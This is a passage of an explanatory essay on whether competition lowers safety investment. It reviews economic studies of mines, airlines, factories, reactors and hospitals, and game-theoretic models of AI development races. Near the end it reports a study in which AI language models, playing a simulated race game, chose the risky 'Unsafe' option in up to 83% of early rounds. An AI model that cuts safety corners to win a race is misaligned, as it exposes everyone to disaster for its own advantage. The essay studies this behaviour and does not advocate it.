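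A struggling airline may have another reason for caution, because it might not survive a second accident. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes research on how airlines changed their fleets after an accident destroyed one of their aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, compared with 29% for those with high profits. The researchers believe the poorer airlines were replacing models they considered unsafe. But selling aircraft also raises cash, which a poor airline needs more, so the sales figures alone can't establish that fear of another crash was the motive. INSEAD Knowledge adds that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to compensate for cost-cutting elsewhere in the firm that they suspect is endangering safety.

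Targets have a similar effect in other industries. Caskey and Ozel found that injuries were more common at firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts, with profit per share equal to the forecast or no more than two cents above it. Their data, according to UCLA Anderson Review, cover 868 firms between 2002 and 2011. At the median workplace of firms that just met forecasts, about 1 worker in 24 had a recorded injury in a year, compared with 1 in 27 at other firms. After adjusting for other differences between firms, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at roughly 12%.

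Caskey and Ozel found that a 10% rise in production per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries at firms that just met their forecasts than at other firms. Injuries also rose when these firms cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The researchers couldn't see the firms' safety budgets, so they couldn't check directly whether managers had cut them.

Caskey and Ozel may understate the harm, because their comparison group includes some firms that also rushed their workers. A firm that rushes its workers and succeeds will often just meet the forecast, but one that rushes them and fails will miss it and so fall into the comparison group.

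Other research supports the idea that pressure to meet financial targets makes workplaces less safe. Short sellers profit when a company's shares fall, so managers facing them have a strong reason to report good results. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Qian, Crilly and colleagues (2023) found 10% more injuries at companies under attack from short sellers. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workplaces executives could easily reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but had more when managers were struggling to meet a forecast. Executives who usually enforced the rules may have pushed workers to hurry during those periods.

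Outside attention can improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms with more analyst coverage, especially those with weak internal oversight or in industries with few union members. Analysts who ask about accidents can make managers more careful throughout the year, even if their forecasts tempt managers to neglect safety when earnings are a cent short of them.

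Managers compromise safety less when injuries are expensive. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for workers' injury insurance. Firms that depended on government contracts also had fewer injuries, since a poor safety record can lose them the next contract. In the mining model, such measures raise the cost of each accident to a firm, which gives it a reason to limit production and buy equipment even when metal prices are high.

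### When a boom is most dangerous

A boom gives firms more cash, which makes them safer, but also more urgency, which makes them more dangerous. The balance depends partly on which precautions a firm needs. Money can buy a stronger cable or a new ventilation fan within weeks, but it can't easily replace the hours that an experienced crew spends teaching new miners to test a roof. If the mining model is right, a boom leaves a mine with newer equipment and less well-trained workers, and a slump does the reverse. Someone who looked only at equipment spending would conclude that the mine had become safer in the boom, even as its injury rate rose.

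Safety is most at risk when a firm is in a hurry and has no spare money. A supplier with heavy debts and a large order to finish has a strong reason to skip precautions and can't borrow to pay for them. A firm one cent short of its profit forecast is in a similar position, because every dollar it spends on safety this quarter makes the target harder to reach. A firm is safest when it has plenty of money and no pressing reason to produce more, as with the gold mine whose owner has just profited from silver.

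Regulators with few inspectors would send them to different places depending on which danger they wanted to prevent. Rose's results support inspecting small airlines with low profits, while Madsen recommends watching airlines that are close to their financial goals. In mining, inspectors should visit more often when the price of a metal rises, starting with underground mines, even if the companies that own them are richer than ever.

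## Whether rivals lower safety that customers cannot see

Matsa found that supermarkets facing competition from Wal-Mart had fewer empty shelves, which shoppers notice. If competition rewards only what customers notice, it should improve visible quality and reduce safety measures they can't see, such as training for a cannery's machine operators.

A firm may still guard against a hidden danger if an accident would cost it a lot of money. Who pays for an accident may therefore matter more than whether customers can see the danger. Economists have tested both ideas by studying times when competition changed, often because a government cut tariffs or stopped setting prices.

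### Small factories and whole industries

From the 1990s, American factories faced rapidly growing competition from China. Few of their customers would have known how often their workers got hurt.

*The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) models a manager who must divide limited time between raising workers' output and preventing accidents. An injury costs the firm money for years, through higher insurance premiums, bad publicity and the lower output of a replacement worker, but only while the firm stays open. When imports threaten a factory with closure, its manager therefore has less reason to prevent injuries, just as an airline that may not survive has less reason to invest in its reputation. In the model, output per worker also rises as safety falls, so a more dangerous factory may appear better run.

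McManus and Schaur tested this with injury records from about 172,000 American plants between 1996 and 2007. Simply comparing imports with injuries could mislead, because a surge in demand for furniture, for example, would increase imports and also keep American furniture makers busier. McManus and Schaur therefore used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to help isolate the import growth that came from China's rising productivity and falling trade costs.

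Chinese imports competing with a plant's products grew by about 128% over an average five-year period. This increase added about 13 percentage points to injury-rate growth at the smallest tenth of plants and about 10 points at the median plant. It had no clear effect at plants with more than 250 workers.

A change in trade policy provided a second test. Until 2001, Congress voted every year on whether Chinese goods would keep their low tariffs. The United States then made the low tariffs permanent. Importers paid the same rates as before but no longer faced the threat of higher ones, which had been greater for some products than for others. McManus and Schaur found that the change added 5.8 points to five-year injury growth at the smallest tenth of plants. The estimates for median and large plants were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

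They estimate that growing Chinese competition caused 62,000 to 90,000 injuries and illnesses a year from 2001 to 2007, about 7% of all cases in American manufacturing.

After the tariff decision, the effect was negligible at first and grew over the following years, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that managers neglect safety in a factory's last months. The five-year comparison also includes only plants that were still reporting injuries at the end, so many of these workers got hurt at plants that survived.

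A lasting shortage of money could explain the delay. Translational Research Center's *Import penetration and workplace safety* (2025) summarises a study by Mao and colleagues of American manufacturers between 2002 and 2011. Chinese competition reduced the firms' revenue, market share and safety investment, and raised their injury rates. The harm was smaller at firms with distinctive products or strong unions. The study also found more binge drinking, especially among men, and suggests that workers became less careful because they feared losing their jobs. Like a price war, imports brought both new rivals and lower profits, so this evidence can't separate the effect of competition from that of a shortage of money.

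Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, found what looks like the opposite. They compared whole industries between 1992 and 2011 and found lower injury rates where Chinese imports had a larger share of the market. When that share rose from 0.3% to 7.1%, the gap between a lightly and a heavily affected industry, the injury rate fell by about 12% of its average. The rate of more serious injuries fell by about 6%, which could be due to chance. Both results were stronger when they compared changes over the full two decades.

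The two findings can both be true, because imports destroyed dangerous jobs faster than safe ones. An invented industry with press operators and office staff shows how:

| | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|
| Press operators | 500 | 250 |
| Injuries per 100 press operators | 8 | 9 |
| Office staff | 500 | 450 |
| Injuries per 100 office staff | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries per 100 workers in the industry | 4.5 | 3.9 |

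An industry's injury rate can fall even when press work becomes more dangerous and office work gets no safer, if half of the press operators leave. In 1992, the most dangerous fifth of manufacturing occupations had about 7.5 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 0.2 in the safest fifth. Lai and colleagues found that import competition moved employment towards the safest occupations and, less certainly, away from the most dangerous. They found no evidence that it made the jobs themselves safer.

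Plant size also helps to reconcile the results. McManus and Schaur found no clear harm at large plants, and one plant with 2,000 workers affects an industry's injury rate as much as 40 plants with 50 workers each.

The tyre industry offers limited evidence of the same process in reverse. In 2009 the United States put a tariff on Chinese tyres, and imports collapsed. An earlier version of the study by Lai, Lu and Ng, *Import Competition and Workplace Safety of the U.S. Manufacturing Sector* (2019), showed that injury rates at American tyre plants in 2010 and 2011 were higher than in comparable industries. Making tyres involves heavy lifting and cutting, so dangerous work may have returned as domestic orders rose. But this evidence covers only one industry over two years, and tyre makers would also have been busier, which can raise injuries by itself.

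In the 2019 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues wrote that import competition had caused some of the improvement in safety. In the 2022 version, they instead described an association and asked readers to interpret it carefully. They had also used the 2001 tariff change as a test and found no effect, but injury trends in the affected industries already differed from those in other industries before 2001. This earlier difference casts some doubt on McManus and Schaur's tariff test, although their method allows for steady differences between industries.

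The plant results matter more for whether competition reduces safety investment, because a company's American injury rate falls when it moves its most dangerous work to China, even if nobody has spent anything on safety. The danger may simply have moved to workers abroad.

### Broken safety rules

As in the mining research, violations of safety rules show a firm's effort more directly than its injury rate does. In *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, Islam, Loriot and Rahman (2025) found that firms facing intense competition violated workplace safety standards more often and paid higher penalties. To test whether competition was the cause, they studied cuts in import tariffs, which let in foreign rivals, because a single firm has little control over their timing. Violations increased after the cuts.

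The effect depended heavily on whether a firm competed by cutting costs or by offering a distinctive product. Pressure from stock analysts made it worse, while unions reduced it. Caskey and Ozel found similar differences at firms trying to meet profit forecasts, where strong unions were also associated with fewer injuries.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, reached the opposite conclusion, also using tariff cuts. They studied about 8,400 publicly listed American companies between 2000 and 2018 and counted their federal penalties for all kinds of misconduct. Workplace safety accounted for about 40% of the violations. To measure competition, they compared the words a company used to describe its products with the changes in its rivals' descriptions. A large overlap suggests that rivals are moving into the company's market.

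In the third of observations with the least competition, 17% of companies had a violation in a given year, compared with 7.4% in the third with the most. Part of this gap arises because companies with violations tended to be larger and to own more plant and machinery. After adjusting for such differences, Chen and colleagues still found that a one-standard-deviation increase in competition was associated with roughly 30% lower penalties. After 36 large tariff cuts, penalties at the affected companies fell by about 19% relative to other companies.

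Chen and colleagues argue that competition increases a company's losses when its misconduct is discovered. Sales grew more slowly after a violation, especially at companies facing strong competition. Violations that harmed employees were associated with lower productivity and more resignations, also especially in competitive markets. Share prices fell further when the company had more rivals. Customers can't inspect a factory, but they, like workers and investors, can learn from a government penalty that something was wrong there.

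The two studies' tariff results may be compatible, because Islam and colleagues tested workplace safety, while Chen and colleagues combined safety with fraud, pollution and other offences. If fraud and pollution fell enough, total penalties could have dropped even while safety became worse. But Chen and colleagues also examined employee-related violations and injury rates separately, using their measure of competition instead of tariffs, and found that both were lower where competition was stronger. The two studies' results for workplace safety are therefore in opposite directions.

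One possible explanation is that they measured different sorts of competition. Rivals with overlapping products may compete through new features, while cheap imports put more pressure on firms to cut costs. The finding by Islam and colleagues that a firm's strategy matters is consistent with this explanation. Another possibility is that companies facing more competition had closed or sold their most dangerous operations. A company that has closed or sold a foundry will no longer have accidents there or penalties for them, even if it spends little on safety.

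Chen and colleagues have weaker evidence that competition increased safety spending. They estimated this spending from the part of selling, general and administrative costs per employee that a company's sales did not explain. Those costs include advertising, so a company that advertises more to hold off rivals could appear to be investing in safety. Chen and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim that competition caused the improvement.

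Competition can also lower safety without changing any manager's behaviour, if careful firms go out of business more often. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive and closed sooner. The advantage of an unsafe workplace was greatest for organisations that already had good prospects. This is the reverse of the pattern in McManus and Schaur's model, where firms become dangerous because they are likely to close.

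Good business prospects could explain both the injuries and the survival in the Oregon result, so it needn't mean that precautions ruin firms. A business with a full order book may hurt more people because it is hurrying, and survive because it has customers. This is consistent with the mining evidence, which shows that injuries rise when output becomes more valuable.

Competition may also make firms slower to adopt safety improvements offered to them. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* describes an experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms that encouraged owners and workers to work together on safety. The programme increased safety training and reduced the number and severity of accidents, without firms needing to hire more people. It worked better in markets with little competition. The researchers varied the programme but not the competition, so something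 else about those markets may explain the difference. Competition is still a plausible explanation, because meetings and training take time from other work, and a manager struggling to keep up with rivals may be less willing to spare it.

### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978, the American government controlled airlines' fares and routes. Airlines couldn't undercut each other, so they competed on service. When the controls ended, critics feared that airlines would save money on maintenance and training, which passengers can't see. The government kept its safety rules.

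*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that accidents per million flights were 54% lower in the ten years after airline deregulation than in the ten years before. The decline closely followed the trend that had begun in the 1950s, although accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

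If airlines had been skimping on maintenance, the accidents that maintenance can prevent should have become a larger share of the total. Rose describes research by Oster and Zorn that sorted accidents by the event that began them and found that those begun by equipment failure fell by 71%, more than accidents in general. Another study, of 42 jet engines at seven airlines, found that airlines waited longer between shop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. The airlines may have cut only maintenance that achieved little.

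New airlines had a worse safety record. From 1979 to 1986, the risk of death per flight was 1 in 11.8 million at established airlines and 1 in 870,000 at a group of 19 newcomers. If every passenger had faced the established airlines' risk, the overall risk would have been about a third lower. But these figures are uncertain because only three newcomers had a fatal accident on a domestic flight, and each had just one. The newcomers carried so few passengers that a single crash greatly changed their rate.

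Competition also changed which aircraft people flew on. Large airlines stopped serving many small towns, and commuter airlines replaced them with smaller planes. Commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 at the largest jet airlines. The difference for a typical passenger was smaller, because the commuter airlines that replaced jets were mostly the bigger and safer ones, and their flights made fewer stops. Allowing for both, Rose puts the risk at 0.87 deaths per million trips by commuter plane and 0.60 by jet. Driving the same routes would have caused about 2 deaths per million trips.

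Lower fares probably prevented more deaths than any decline in airline safety could have caused, because they persuaded people to fly instead of drive. Rose considers one estimate, that deregulation prevented 1,700 road deaths a year, implausibly high, but calculates that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. Airlines didn't save these lives by investing in safety, but a government deciding whether to allow competition would want to count them.

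Airline safety did not collapse after 1978, but the record can't rule out a smaller effect, because deregulation applied to the whole industry at once and left no comparable airlines under the old rules. Aircraft and navigation were improving anyway, so accidents might have fallen faster without competition. Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, so some airlines may have become more dangerous while the industry as a whole became safer.

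### Reactors that lose money when they stop

Nuclear power offers a better comparison because only about half of America's reactors entered competitive markets. Around 2000, many electric utilities sold their reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set prices to cover the utilities' costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at the wholesale market price.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Safety improved at the reactors with new owners. They had fewer fires and fewer unplanned changes in power, a sign of malfunction. Regulators took serious enforcement action against them less often, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced much more electricity after the sales, which one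 might expect to cause more malfunctions.

Hausman suggests that the new owners were more careful because a shutdown cost them more. A reactor costs little to run, so it earns a large margin on each unit of electricity. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. Each day offline costs its owner $720,000, and a two-week shutdown costs about $10 million. A $1 million pump overhaul that cuts the chance of such a shutdown from 20% to 5% would save the owner $1.5 million on average. A utility that could recover 80% of the loss by charging customers more would save only $0.3 million, so it would have no financial reason to do the overhaul.

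This incentive has a weakness, because some precautions require the owner to stop the reactor. A five-day inspection costs $3.6 million in lost profit, plus the inspectors' pay. High profits therefore encourage owners to prevent breakdowns but discourage them from stopping the reactor to look for problems. The owner's choice depends on whether the regulator would order a much longer shutdown if it discovered the problem later, as happened to Northeast Utilities in the 1990s.

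Hausman therefore argues that the result depends on a strong regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. Without one, owners would invest too little, because the law limits what they would have to pay after a catastrophe. Owners could also invest too little in a plant that is about to close for good. The quality of the inspectors may matter too. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that American regulators tended to send less experienced inspectors to nuclear plants far from their regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The researchers estimate that even this small change would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue.

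The finding that safety improved is less secure than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of the main measures of reactor safety. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect. They could not distinguish this effect from zero when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. An effect that depends on two years is unlikely to reflect a general change in how companies manage reactors. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

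The two sides disagree about whether the sales improved safety, but neither found that the sales made it worse. Critics had expected profit-seeking owners to neglect safety and leave the public to bear the consequences. However, the sales changed who managed the reactors as well as how the reactors earned money, so better managers may deserve some of the credit. None of these measures captures the risk of a meltdown, which is the danger people fear most. Preventing minor malfunctions probably makes a meltdown less likely, but meltdowns are too rare to check this against the record.

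### What customers see and what they want

If competition improves only what people notice, it should improve companies' public reputations. Two studies of corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's voluntary efforts to benefit society, suggest that it does. *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) found that American manufacturers responded to large tariff cuts by increasing their CSR. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Ding, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used data from 48 countries and found that companies' CSR scores rose when countries strengthened their competition laws, and rose more where people valued CSR more.

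These scores are a poor measure of safety. They combine a company's treatment of workers and the environment with matters such as charity, and a company can improve its score by adopting a policy that prevents no accidents. Islam and colleagues found more safety violations after tariff cuts, while Flammer found more good conduct of the kind the public can see. Both results are consistent with firms under pressure moving effort from hidden safety to public reputation, but neither study shows that the same firms did both. Chen and colleagues also found evidence against such a shift, since companies facing more competition committed fewer violations but did no more to benefit their workers, customers and communities.

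English hospitals provide a clearer comparison, because the same hospitals produced both visible and hidden quality. In 1991 the government made public hospitals compete for contracts to treat patients. Buyers of care could easily compare waiting times but had little information on death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times and higher death rates after heart attacks. Hospitals have a limited number of doctors and nurses, and those working to shorten a waiting list are not available for emergencies.

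A later reform had the opposite result. From 2006, the government fixed the price of each treatment and gave patients more choice of hospital. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, found that death rates then fell more where hospitals had more competitors. When hospitals can't win business by charging less, they have more reason to compete on quality. The contrast suggests that price competition endangers hidden safety more than competition in general does. This may also be why Chinese imports had worse effects than rivals with similar products.

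Sometimes customers can see how careful a firm is and want it to be less careful. In New York State, private garages test whether cars emit too much pollution. A driver whose car fails may face an expensive repair, while the pollution from a car that wrongly passes affects everyone nearby. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The garages were doing what their customers wanted, to the detriment of other people.

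### Sorting the cases

Visibility alone predicts these results poorly. The cost of failure to the firm does better:

| Case | Can customers see how safe it is? | Does a failure cost the firm much? | Safety under competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small factories facing imports | No | Less if the factory may close | Worse |
| Large factories facing imports | No | Yes, they expect to survive | No clear change |
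| Airlines after 1978 | Only after a crash | Yes, and regulators enforce standards | No clear change |
| Reactors in competitive markets | No | Yes, through shutdowns | No worse, perhaps better |
| English heart attack care in the 1990s | No | Little | Worse |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but they want leniency | Only if the state catches the garage | Worse |

Under competition, safety fell in each case where the firm could expect to escape most of the cost of failure, and did not clearly fall where the firm expected to pay. Competition did not always reduce hidden safety or improve what customers can see. Reactors and large factories did not clearly become more dangerous, and emissions tests did not become stricter.

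That pattern is suggestive, but six cases can't establish a general rule, and it is easier to decide who bears the harm from a failure once the result is known. The airlines are the most doubtful case. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that an airline's shareholders bear only a small part of the harm from a crash, so on that basis alone we might have expected safety to suffer. Government safety rules probably explain much of why it didn't.

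In most of these cases, the consequences of failure depend on a regulator. Reactor owners fear shutdowns partly because a regulator can prolong them, and the companies that Chen and colleagues studied lost customers after an agency had found and penalised a violation. A garage that passes a dirty car has little to fear unless the state checks its work. Competition can strengthen these penalties by giving customers and workers alternatives, but it doesn't reveal the hidden danger.

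The cost of failure can't explain why Islam and colleagues found more safety violations under competition and Chen and colleagues found fewer, since both studied firms that faced penalties for breaking the rules. Unsafe firms in Oregon also lasted longer than careful ones, though they should have closed sooner if they paid for their accidents. Either their accidents cost them less than the precautions would have, or they had enough business to afford both the accidents and the penalties.

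## Whether a secure leader spends its lead on safety

A competitor that is far enough ahead can stop to test its technology and still win. This is the most direct form of the claim that competitors invest more in safety when they are secure. People also use it in policy debates to argue that helping a careful country or company get further ahead protects everyone, because the leader can use the extra months to make the technology safe. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead depends on the same idea.

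Governments are already trying to build leads, though not mainly for safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) notes that the United States subsidised domestic chip factories in 2022 and tightened restrictions on chip exports, while the Chinese state invested heavily in its own production.

At the rate of learning that Gan assumes, a leader that spent a six-month lead on safety research would cut the later danger by about 40%. A lead lets the leader delay for this research without falling behind, but it will do so only if it knows that it is ahead and prefers safety to other uses of the time.

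### How much safety a lead allows

In the simplest race model of Armstrong and colleagues, no team knows how capable anyone is. They also solved a version in which every team knows every other team's capability. A team's score is still its capability minus its safety, and the highest score still wins. Suppose that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a gap Δ, and that the leader chooses a safety level *s*:

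1. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, because it can make up the gap only by cutting precautions.
2. If it overtakes, its AI is safe with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, it receives 1 − *e* when the leader's AI is safe, where *e* is its enmity towards the leader. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
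4. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. A higher level would tempt the follower to reduce its own safety and overtake. With enmity of 1, a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, and a gap of 0.8 allows 0.8. If a leader with a gap of 0.2 tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3. It would prefer a nearly 30% chance of a safe victory to a defeat it considers as bad as a disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the same gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4.

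The leader in this model spends its whole lead on safety because winning by a wider margin would not increase its prize. Once victory is certain, only a disaster can reduce its payoff. A real company may earn more by finishing sooner, so the formula is best read as an upper limit on the leader's safety.

A leader can also use a lead only once. That is enough if there is a single prize, as in the model. But AI companies release one system after another, and a company that uses a six-month lead to test one system may have no lead over its rival when it starts work on the next.

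### When the follower gambles

Because the highest score always wins in this model, the follower knows exactly what it must do to overtake the leader. Stafford and colleagues studied a less predictable race between two states. In each period, a state either deploys the technology or waits to understand it better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the follower may catch up. A state that deploys can choose a powerful version it understands poorly or a weaker, safer one. Choosing the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

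Some of their results support the idea that a lead gives the leader time. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is too far behind to have much chance, the follower doesn't deploy a risky version. The danger is then lower than if the follower caught up.

But a hostile follower will cut corners if it is close enough to win that way. The danger then falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner who is behind but could still win by taking a short cut. A runner who is level may not need to cheat, and one who is far behind may give up. The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, deploying early both to win and to prevent the follower's even riskier attempt.

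A moderate lead can therefore be more dangerous than no lead, which cannot happen in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A policy such as export controls might increase the danger if it left a hostile rival slightly behind, even if leaving the rival hopelessly behind would reduce it.

Such policies may also make the rival more hostile. Under the formula Δ/*e*, a policy that widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.5 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the safety the leader can sustain from 0.8 to 0.5. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, more enmity never reduces the danger. Anyone proposing to widen a lead therefore needs to estimate both how far the follower will fall behind and how it will react.

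The follower's technology may be dangerous even if the follower loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended the model of Armstrong and colleagues for races between two states. When the higher score always wins and the gap Δ is smaller than the enmity *e*, the follower chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the follower 0.2. With enmity of 1, the follower takes no precautions.

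The loser's precautions make no difference if only the winner can cause a disaster. But rivals often test a technology many times before one of them wins, and any test could go wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both states take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions also affect the danger, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 1, giving the two states equal influence over the danger can halve the safety each chooses. So a leader that slows down to test its own technology protects against only part of the danger.

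### Knowing who is ahead

A lead can reassure a leader only if the leader knows about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both sides'. Luck also affects who wins in their model. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* sets how strongly the difference in scores affects the outcome. When *m* is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and a state ahead by 0.5 wins 95%.

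Learning a rival's capability can make a race less dangerous if the gap proves wide, or more dangerous if it proves narrow. Which effect is stronger depends on luck. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public reduces the danger when *m* is below about 6 and increases it when *m* is higher.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which luck plays no part. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When both are known, the leader is far enough ahead for complete safety only a quarter of the time. A capable team that knows only its own strength can assume that it is probably ahead and take precautions, but it cuts those precautions if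 it learns that its rival is just as capable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which showed the Americans that their rival was further along than they had thought. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, then revived a delayed project. The United States failed in a launch attempt in December and succeeded in January.

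The United States was less well informed about long-range missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning them out "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would think they were behind and give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

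This case supports the objection that a leader may not know it leads, and it suggests that bluffing can provoke a rival instead of discouraging it. It fits the model imperfectly, because states in the model may not know each other's capability but do know how likely each level is, whereas the Air Force was badly wrong. The Americans also didn't slow down when they learned that they were ten to one ahead. Four years later, they had more than 1,000 missiles. The number of missiles isn't a measure of safety, and the United States may have wanted a large arsenal whatever the Soviet Union had, but there is no sign here that discovering a lead led to restraint.

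AI companies may have similar trouble judging their position. A company with the best model on the market can't rule out that a rival is testing a better one in private. If it assumes a rival is, it will hurry even when it is well ahead.

### Scientists who race to publish

Some of the clearest evidence on the effect of competition on careful work comes from biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied about 20,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data.

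Hill and Stein couldn't observe how much competition each team expected, so they used facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein came from, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Proteins with more predicted citations should attract more teams, and they did. At the 90th percentile of predicted citations, two teams were working on the same protein at once in about 10% of cases, compared with 6% at the 10th percentile.

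The more promising proteins might also have been harder to study, which would lower quality even without a race. To separate the two explanations, Hill and Stein compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If difficulty alone explains the lower quality, both kinds of team should do worse on promising proteins.

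| Difference between the most and least promising proteins | Scientists competing for credit | After subtracting the difference among structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | 2.5 months shorter | More than 4 months shorter |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.4 lower |

The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on the promising proteins, while the competing scientists spent less time on them. Quality fell in both, but less in the structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, because some members of these groups probably also cared about being first. Differences between careful and careless scientists don't explain the result, since the same scientist did worse work on more promising proteins. Adjusting for protein size reduced the original estimate of 0.7 by only about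 10%.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields. They led a randomly chosen group to expect strong competition, and those scientists planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Answers about an imagined project are weaker evidence than finished work, but because the assignment was random, competition probably caused the difference.

The lower quality mattered in practice because about 35% of the competing scientists' structures did not meet a proposed resolution standard for drug design. Later teams usually recovered most of the lost quality, but repeating the work on a typical protein costs about $120,000. Nobody can correct a rushed safety test this way after a catastrophe.

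This is good evidence that a contested prize makes people hurry and do worse work. It is weaker evidence about how leaders behave, because the researchers in Hill and Stein's model can't see one another's progress and no team knows that it is ahead. The structural-genomics groups resemble a secure leader in that they had little to fear from a rival, but that was because they didn't much want the prize. A company that has spent billions of dollars getting ahead wants the prize very much, and may behave differently.

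### Games with a leader and a follower

Games let researchers observe how people act when they know whether they are ahead. Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 people in two-player races. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave them a higher immediate payment. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points.

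The winner then risked losing everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the race's maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds of a race with a 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Players responded most clearly to what their opponent had just done. If a player had played Safe in the previous round, seeing the opponent play Unsafe raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about 80%. The evidence that a player's position affected their choice is weaker. After both players had played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers did not adjust for each player's first choice.

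Players who had just played Unsafe did not become more careful when they were ahead. This is a problem for the argument that a lead encourages safety, because playing Unsafe was also the fastest way to take the lead. The players most likely to be ahead were therefore those who had taken risks.

Players who were behind may have gambled partly because of the game's rules. Only a winner could suffer the setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for playing Unsafe without danger. A real laboratory can have an accident even when it is losing a race. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risks, so the game had no shared hazard. Domingos and Han had planned to test whether players were more careful when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and they found no difference. They analysed position only afterwards, and they did not assign leads at random.

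Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to AI language models. In the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers also ran races with three to five players, all copies of the same model, and recorded how often each copy played Unsafe when it was leading, in the middle or last:

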